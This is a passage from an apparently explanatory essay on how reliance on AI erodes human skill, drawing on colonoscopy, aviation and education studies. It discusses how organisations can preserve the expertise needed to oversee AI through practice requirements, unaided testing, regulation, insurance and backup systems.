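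Age can't explain much of the fall either. Doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of older ones. For age alone to lower detection by six points, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 points, but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so the groups may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the time of year could have affected detection.

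The results on days with AI strengthen this objection. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. The same AI had raised detection by about a fifth in a randomised trial, so if nothing else had changed, doctors using it in Poland should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients. A change in the patients would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Deskilling could have done the same, if doctors had stopped searching thoroughly and the AI only partly made up for it.

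Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI. If doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days, they may do worse without it than they did before they had ever used it.

Some experts blamed the workload. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which partly replaced screening colonoscopies that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

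Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose their skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The study can't settle this because the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. It measured how the doctors performed on ordinary days without AI (the third column of the table above), and didn't test what they could do with full effort.

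In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. But those figures are based on only about 90 advanced adenomas, too few to rule out a serious decline.

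Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious in December 2025, when they and a co-author replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics. They described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

Nobody has yet repeated the Polish study with a stronger design, but a Norwegian trial examined a similar question. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

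| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Part of the improvement in the less experienced group's average remained, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. This remaining improvement almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors.

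For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. That range excludes the 31% fall that Budzyń and colleagues estimated, but their estimate was also uncertain, ranging from 11% to 47%. Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest decline.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The two studies, both co-authored by Yuichi Mori, therefore don't contradict each other.

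A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because its doctors kept using AI for some patients. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination units. Fifty-three doctors took part (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Over three years, detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the hospital installed AI got better at finding them without it.

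This is reassuring, but three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out a more worrying result in the same data, that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in patients examined without AI. It suggests that the AI may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. If so, the problem is what doctors overlook while using the AI, which testing them without it would never reveal. But the hospital didn't assign patients to the units at random, so the patients examined without AI may have had more cancers.

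We can learn little about any particular doctor from these studies. Researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies by one doctor in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 42 in the first period and 34 in the second. A hospital that wants to know whether one doctor's skill is fading will need to test that doctor on cases with known answers.

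### What pilots keep and what they forget

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 of them to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours' experience. Only two said they at least sometimes practised without the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls.

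Even so, they controlled the aircraft fairly well without either. On the way to the airport, they left the assigned course on one of 48 occasions, compared with none on autopilot. They strayed from the assigned speed on seven occasions, compared with four on autopilot, and from the assigned altitude on five, compared with one. These differences weren't statistically significant, but with 16 pilots the study could have missed a moderate decline.

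The pilots had more trouble with the mental side of flying. Casner and colleagues asked them to navigate by radio beacons instead of using the flight computer. All 16 had trained extensively with beacons, but none still practised with them. They missed an assigned altitude on five of 32 occasions, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand along a route in the flight computer and strayed from their altitude, the average error was only 732 feet. Errors of thousands of feet suggest that they lost track of what to do next, rather than failed to hold the aircraft steady. The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, and the pilots had difficulty recognising failures on their own.

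About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. How often their minds wandered during automated flight correlated with how well they did on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep the skills these tasks test if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But the researchers tested each pilot only once, so they couldn't measure how much anyone's skill had declined or tell whether mind-wandering caused the decline.

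Recent practice seems to matter more than a long career. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Recent flying predicted their performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

In an earlier simulator experiment, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues found a large difference in manual flying skill between long-haul captains and short-haul first officers, who land far more often (*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*).

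| | 27 long-haul captains | 30 short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| Total flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence | 7 | 2 |

The captains had more than four times as much experience, but their typical deviation from the correct path was over twice as large. The difference in how many exceeded the limits could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07), but the difference in accuracy is too large to be. The comparison doesn't prove that practice was the reason, because the captains were also 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft.

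### How fast different skills fade

Casner and colleagues describe a classic 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees still handled the controls well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of which steps they had done.

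Reviews of other kinds of work find the same pattern. Much of this research comes from the armed forces because soldiers have to stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real (MITRE, *The Doing*, 2021). In 1998, Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles on skill decay and found that performance fell by an average of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a normal distribution, a typical person would by then do worse than about 92% of people did just after training. Skills faded faster when the work was mental or depended on accuracy than when it was physical.

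Checking an AI's output is usually mental work that depends on accuracy, so it is probably one of the skills that fade quickly. But the rates in these reviews are for people who stopped practising completely. A clinician who looks at films alongside the software's answer still gets some practice and may lose skill more slowly. The difference depends on whether they study the film or only glance at it, so an organisation can't simply apply these rates to its own staff.

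Skills can also disappear without anyone noticing until the machine is gone. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team, which looked at accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they discovered they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system wasn't AI, and the study doesn't show when during those years they forgot.

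### When people never learn the skill

Newcomers face a different risk, because they may rely on AI before they have any skill to lose. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts in the tasks they hand over to AI agents. Such people would be poor at supervising the agents, and refresher training could not restore skills they never had.

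Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them, and gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. Lenharo reports that those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is what someone checking an AI's work has to do. They also didn't finish the task significantly faster.

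How engineers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who let it write the code or fix their errors averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it about concepts, or had it explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% or more, about the same as engineers without AI. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn in the first place. Some of these groups also had only two to four people. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last.

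*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some practised with no AI. Others used a version of the chatbot designed to encourage the better kind of use, which gave hints written with teachers' help instead of full answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

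| | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. Students who got hints avoided most of the harm, but they learned no more than those without AI, although they had done far better in practice. A manager who judged either group by its assisted work would therefore have badly misjudged its unaided skill.

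### Getting better by studying a stronger machine

People can also learn from a machine that outperforms them. Shin, Kim and colleagues used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, 2023). The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and players began to study similar programs. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

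Because a program rated the moves, players could improve their scores by memorising moves that programs rate highly. But the programs are much stronger than any person, so copying their moves in a match probably does make someone a better player. The researchers also couldn't compare these players with similar ones without access to the programs, so other changes in the game may have contributed.

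Go players use AI differently from the students with the ordinary chatbot. They can choose a move, see what the program would have played, and work out why it was better. Then they have to play real matches without it, which gives them regular practice and quickly shows whether they have learned anything. Most people who check an AI's output see its answer first and never have to work alone. A hospital could copy part of the Go players' routine by having clinicians make their own judgment before seeing the software's, then telling them whether they or the software had been right.

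## Maintaining the expertise that oversight needs

Practising without the machine takes time, and paying people for their contribution gives them little reason to do it. Someone whose skill matters only when the AI fails contributes almost nothing while it works, and so earns almost nothing. By the time the organisation needs them, they may have left or lost the skill.

### Paying people to stay ready

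Suppose a hospital's fracture-detection software has a 1 in 24 chance each month of failing for a day. On that day, a clinician who had stayed in practice would prevent $60,000 of harm. Staying in practice costs the clinician $1,000 a month in time and effort. If the hospital paid them the full value of the harm they prevented, they would earn an average of $2,500 a month. But they would have a 60% chance of earning nothing in a year and a 36% chance of earning nothing in two, so they might well stop practising or find other work.

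Leave-one-out pay also undervalues backup staff. If the hospital keeps three clinicians ready in case one is ill, and two can handle a failure, this scheme counts each one's contribution as zero whenever all three turn up, because the other two would have been enough.

The hospital could instead pay a monthly retainer to anyone who passes a test of unaided reading, whether or not the software fails, so that it knows who is ready before it needs them. The retainer required depends on how well the test detects a lack of practice. In the test described earlier, with 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 14, someone who catches 80% of errors passes 91% of the time, and someone who catches half passes 6% of the time. If a clinician would catch 80% with practice and half without it, a retainer of about $1,170 is enough to make practising worthwhile, and the hospital pays $1,070 a month on average.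 With only five planted errors, the retainer has to be about $1,820 and the average cost rises to $1,340, still well below $2,500.

The test has to count false alarms as well as misses, and it has to resemble the work people would do if the software failed. If the software is most likely to fail on films from a new type of scanner, the hospital should test people on those films.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

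Gan and Gan model how much skill an organisation will keep if it weighs the cost of training against the harm from missed errors. Its people detect errors in three ways: by noticing what anyone could notice, by using their trained skill, and by using an automated checker. They lose 15% of their skill each period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker has a 3% chance of breaking down in each period it is working, and it then stays down for about eight periods on average.

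The table compares three organisations that are identical except for their checkers. Each has had a long spell without a breakdown, and its people wrongly dispute 5% of correct answers.

| | Weak checker | Medium checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
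| Errors caught five periods later | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker lets people's skill decline because it gains little from that skill on ordinary days. If all three organisations had people as skilled as those in the first column, then by the model's formula, detection would rise from 47% to 87% with the weak checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.9% with the strong one. Without any checker, it would rise from 13% to 75%. The organisation pays for practice in every period but badly needs the skill only during breakdowns.

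The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, even after counting all the harm from missed errors. Over a long history, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one. But during breakdowns it misses 41.3% with the strong checker and 23.0% with the weak one. Gan and Gan chose the costs and rates for illustration, so the fall from 99% to 21% is not a prediction for real hospitals. More generally, they find that a better checker reduces spending on skill whenever it makes additional skill less useful on ordinary days.

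Sometimes a checker makes skill more useful instead. In the model, this can happen only if the organisation limits false alarms to less than about 2.3% and catches fewer than half of the errors. Under such a strict limit, skill or the checker alone may give people too little evidence to dispute an answer, while the two together give enough. If the limit is 1%, for example, adding a little skill might raise detection from 3.4% to 11.4% without a checker (8.0 percentage points) and from 11.4% to 20.4% with a weak one (9.1 points). The organisation then has more reason to train people after it buys the checker. Outside the model, some tools would have the same effect because only an expert can interpret their results.

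The length of breakdowns also matters. Two checkers may each be down 20% of the time, one in short, unconnected breakdowns and the other in long ones. With short breakdowns, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 in the model's units whether or not the checker is working today. With long ones, it is worth 1.98 while the checker is working and 4.38 while it is down. An organisation that looks only at average uptime would miss this difference.

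### Testing people with and without the AI

An organisation can measure its people's skill with planted cases mixed among correct ones. It records the hit rate, which is the share of planted errors that people dispute, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers they dispute. Gan and Gan combine the two in the sensitivity index, a standard measure from psychology:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

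Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Someone who catches 50% of errors and disputes 5% of correct answers has a d′ of 1.645. Someone who catches 80% and disputes 20% has a d′ of 1.68. The second person catches more errors mainly because they object more readily, since they are barely better at telling errors from correct answers.

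Squaring d′ gives a measure that adds up across independent sources of evidence. The organisation can therefore find out what its people and its AI each contribute by testing people under different conditions. These are the figures for the medium checker in the model:

| Test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people without AI | 12.6% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
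| Trained people without AI | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Trained people with AI | 91.1% | 5% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

Training adds 2.46 to d′ squared and the AI adds 6.25. To catch 90% of errors without the AI, people would need a d′ of 2.93. Training would then have to add 8.31 to d′ squared, about 3.4 times what it adds now.

The organisation should also test the AI alone on the same cases. If people and the AI notice different things, and people make full use of what the AI shows them, the AI's own d′ squared should be about 6.25. If it is, but people with AI catch only 80% of errors instead of 91.1%, the AI is adding only about 3.5 to their d′ squared. People may be accepting wrong answers because of automation bias, or they and the AI may rely on the same evidence. If the AI shows only a pass or fail rather than a graded score, the missing detail explains some of the shortfall. Repeating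 the AI's test on fresh cases can also reveal whether it has become less accurate.

Small tests give imprecise results. With 100 planted errors and 100 correct cases, the d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, and the squared d′ of 2.71 has a standard error of about 0.8. Using 400 correct cases reduces the standard error of d′ to 0.16. The extra cases help because false alarms are rare, so their rate is hard to estimate from a small sample. The smaller test is precise enough to distinguish a squared d′ of 2.71 from the 8.56 that a 90% hit rate requires. But it can't detect a drop of 0.37 in squared d′, which is what these people would lose in one period without practice. Even the average change across ten people, each tested twice, would have a standard error about as large as that loss.

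To estimate how quickly skill fades, the organisation has to repeat the tests over a longer time and record how much people practised in between. Chance makes skill seem to fade faster than it does, because people who score well through luck usually do worse next time. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test into two halves and using the score on one half to correct for noise in the other. They also propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and testing their unaided skill throughout, which would show much more clearly than the Polish colonoscopy study whether the tool caused a decline.

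These tests cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, so a clinician who finds every planted wrist fracture may still miss a bone tumour.

### Having enough skill until training takes effect

An organisation may plan to retrain people when the AI fails, but they will need to do the work before the training takes effect. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training first helps four periods after the failure. If the organisation needs a skill level of 1 throughout, it can't start with exactly 1, because skill would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training helped. It has to start with

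1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1. If training took 12 periods to help, the starting level would have to be 3.19.

For the medium checker, an organisation that wants to catch 50% of errors throughout the four periods therefore needs to be able to catch about 60% when the failure begins. A test score of exactly 50% would give false reassurance.

Training already under way reduces the starting level of expertise needed. If trainees will add 0.2 one period after the failure, a starting level of 1.15 is enough. A lower starting level is also enough if people regain skill by doing the work by hand during the failure, or if the organisation can bring in outside help sooner. But the help has to be certain to arrive, so a contract with a named group of readers is more useful than a plan to recruit some.

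### What a minimum standard costs

An organisation that minimises its expected costs may keep very little of the skill it would need in a rare AI failure. It could instead set a minimum, such as enough skill to catch at least half of the errors whenever the AI fails. In the model, this minimum adds no cost with the weak or medium checker, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the strong checker, it adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701 per period, or about 15%.

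Even so, the strong checker is the best choice. With the floor it costs 0.807 per period, compared with 1.203 for the medium checker. An organisation worried about deskilling can therefore adopt better AI, as long as it spends some of the savings on practice. With a floor, the organisation also doesn't need to estimate how often the AI will fail, which is difficult if the AI has rarely failed before.

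Accepting more false alarms is an easier way to catch more errors during a failure. If the organisation with the strong checker lets its people dispute 20% of correct answers instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% when the checker first fails. At the 20% rate, they would need skill worth 4.26 to catch 90% of errors, instead of 8.31 at the 5% rate.

Someone still has to settle the extra disputes. If 10 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, accepting the higher false-alarm rate would catch about three more errors but produce about 149 more false alarms. A hospital with one senior radiologist could perhaps manage that for a day, but not for a month. It should plan who will settle these disputes and which cases can wait.

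### Practice rules for reactors and cockpits

Some regulators already require people to practise. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires operators at nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning.

Operators also have to pass an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a programme lasting no more than two years. Each year they practise responding to events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, using a simulator for those they can't perform at the plant. Every two years they practise responding to a fault in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction.

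Airline pilots have a simpler minimum. The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires them to have made at least three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or a suitable simulator. A pilot who hasn't done so must make three of each under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. Other rules cover training and tests.

The 90-day rule doesn't require pilots to fly by hand, so it may not preserve the skill they need if the automation fails. The long-haul captains in the earlier simulator experiment averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, about three times the US minimum, but they were less than half as accurate as the short-haul first officers. Gan and Gan report that the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency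 was not well equipped to determine how often they did.

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations using AI could copy three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for those who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on a number of hours. A hospital might start by having every clinician read 50 films a month without the software, then raise or lower the number after seeing their test scores. The hospital can also put this practice to use by comparing the readings with the software's and sending any disagreements to the senior radiologist.

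The 50 films should include some difficult ones, because routine films may not prepare people for the cases they would face if the system failed. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating the job of overseeing AI agents, to protect attention, and training overseers to recognise when they are tired.

### What EU law asks of overseers

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose whom to hire. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's answers and, where appropriate, stop it safely. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match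 before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations remain free to decide how to organise this.

Neither article defines how competent people have to be, requires a test without the AI, or sets a minimum amount of practice. A hospital could appoint an experienced clinician on the day it installed the software and never check whether they could still read films unaided. A regulator might argue that a clinician whose skill had faded badly no longer had the necessary competence, but the Act sets no threshold for judging this. The Commission has to issue guidelines on both articles, and these could fill the gap.

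These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For some regulated products, the Commission can limit how Article 14 applies if other EU law gives at least as much protection.

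The Act already requires organisations to support their staff's "AI literacy", but the Omnibus added that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. AI literacy is also different from professional skill. A clinician may understand the software well and still be unable to read an X-ray without it.

### Who trains the next generation of checkers

Practice rules can preserve the skills of current experts, but their successors also need training. In many professions, juniors used to learn by doing routine work that paid for part of their training. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses the term "Missing Junior Loop" for what happens when AI takes over that work. Firms save money now, but fewer people gain the experience they need to check AI later. Experts may add to the problem by recording what they know to train the AI that replaces them.

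A firm may decline to train juniors even when employers as a whole would benefit. Suppose a trainee costs $45,000 more than having AI do the same work, and later becomes a checker worth $90,000 more to an employer than their wages. If the trainee has a 40% chance of staying, the firm can expect to gain only $36,000, so it doesn't hire them. Other employers would gain $54,000 on average, but they have no reason to pay for someone else's trainee. Firms could solve this by sharing the cost, for example through an industry training fund. A firm could also offer retention bonuses to make trainees more likely to stay, although that leaves it with less of the gain.

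An organisation can't always make up for a shortage of experts by adding people. Gan and Gan use the example of ICLR, a large AI research conference where reviewers assess papers and more senior area chairs weigh the reviews. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60%. The number of reviewers more than doubled after the conference began requiring authors to review, but the number of area chairs rose by only 32%, so each area chair had about 14 papers instead of 12.

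Catalini and colleagues argue that the same imbalance could affect the whole economy. AI keeps making work cheaper to produce, while the cost of checking it depends on people's limited time and experience. Firms that use unchecked output keep the savings, while others bear much of the risk. Measured output could then keep rising while a growing share of it is wrong or useless. Their argument is theoretical, and AI can also lower the cost of checking, for example by finding evidence or giving trainees realistic exercises.

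Society might lose shared knowledge as well as people who can check AI. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) describes a model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which shared knowledge collapses only if people readily cut their own efforts when AI can help and AI agents are also more accurate than a certain threshold.

### Whether liability and insurance reward skill

Firms keep too little skill partly because they don't bear all the harm when they miss an error. In Gan and Gan's model, a firm that has the medium checker and bears only 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter of the skill it would keep if it bore all the harm. When the checker first fails, the firm catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. Making firms liable for more of the harm would give them a stronger reason to maintain skill, but liability insurance can weaken that reason.

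Bauer studies firms that promise to compensate clients for any AI errors the firms fail to catch. Suppose the AI makes an error on 1% of jobs, and a firm promises $10,000 for each error it misses. A firm whose staff have kept their skills catches 80% of the errors, so it expects to pay $20 per job. A firm whose staff have lost their skills catches only 20%, so it expects to pay $80. If clients pay $55 more for a job with this promise, only the skilled firm can profitably offer it, so clients can tell from the promise which firm is skilled.

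Now suppose both firms insure 90% of what they might have to pay. If half of the insurer's customers are skilled but it can't tell which, it charges each firm $45 a job before fees. With an audit, it can charge according to skill.

| | Skilled firm's cost per job | Unskilled firm's cost per job | Saved by keeping skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Insurance without an audit | $47 | $53 | $6 |
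| Insurance with a full audit | $20 | $80 | $60 |

Without an audit, both firms can profitably make the promise for $55, so clients can no longer learn anything from it. The firms also lose 90% of the financial reward for keeping their skills. Clients can use the promise to identify skilled firms only when a job's stakes fall within a certain range. Bauer finds that giving an insurer more money to cover claims doesn't widen that range unless the insurer also inspects the firms.

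Bauer suggests that insurers could audit training logs, staff rosters and drills for handling unusual cases. Such audits would show that people practised, but not whether they are still good at the job, so results of unaided tests would be better evidence. Liability gives firms a reason to keep their staff skilled only if clients can prove that the firm missed an error. If they can prove it only half the time, every saving in the table is halved.

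According to Bauer, some insurers began offering policies specifically for AI liability in 2025 and 2026, while exclusions for generative AI started to appear in general liability policies in January 2026. A firm without cover has more to lose from missed errors, which may encourage it to maintain its expertise. But a small firm that couldn't pay a large claim anyway may take the risk. The model also doesn't estimate how many insurers will find audits worth their cost.

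### When a backup or a shutdown is cheaper

People are only one way to prepare for a failure. Suppose the hospital in the first example could send its films to another hospital on the day the software failed, for $15,000. With one failure every two years, that averages $625 a month, compared with $1,070 for the clinician's retainer. If the other hospital reads the films just as well and as quickly, the retainer would be a waste of money.

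A second automated checker may also do better than people. If the organisation with the strong checker added a backup that was as good as the weak checker and kept working when the main one failed, it would catch about 53% of errors instead of 21.5%, without any extra training. Gan and Gan accept that if other evidence is good enough, the organisation may not need a human reserve.

Backups can fail for the same reason as the system they replace. Suppose two checkers are each down 3% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once 0.09% of the time. If half of each checker's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as an outage at a cloud provider they both use, both are down about 1.5% of the time, or 17 times as often. Even when both are running, they can miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI gives false confidence when the systems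 share blind spots.

Sending films elsewhere has a similar weakness. One hospital with skilled readers could support 20 others if their software failed on different days. But if a faulty update stopped the software they all shared, the supporting hospital would receive films from all 20 at once, and its own readers would have lost their software too. A shared reserve of readers is an efficient way to cover local failures, but the hospitals need to know how much of it they could use if the software failed everywhere.

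When an AI system is unavailable, stopping the work is often safest if a delay does little harm. A labelling company can wait a week for its AI to return, and a software team can postpone an update. A hospital can postpone some scans, but not those of someone badly hurt in a car crash. An organisation should therefore work out how many cases can't wait and keep enough skilled people to handle them. That may be far fewer people than it would need to carry on as normal without the AI.

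All of these alternatives depend on someone noticing that the AI has failed. An outage is obvious, but software that starts missing one kind of fracture may appear to work normally. The organisation can detect such failures by regularly testing the software on new cases with known answers. For many kinds of work, the organisation will still need a few people who can establish those answers without relying on the AI.

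Stopping safely can also take skill. Every year, US reactor operators have to practise shutting down the plant, and every two years they practise responding to a loss of the cooling that a reactor still needs after shutdown.
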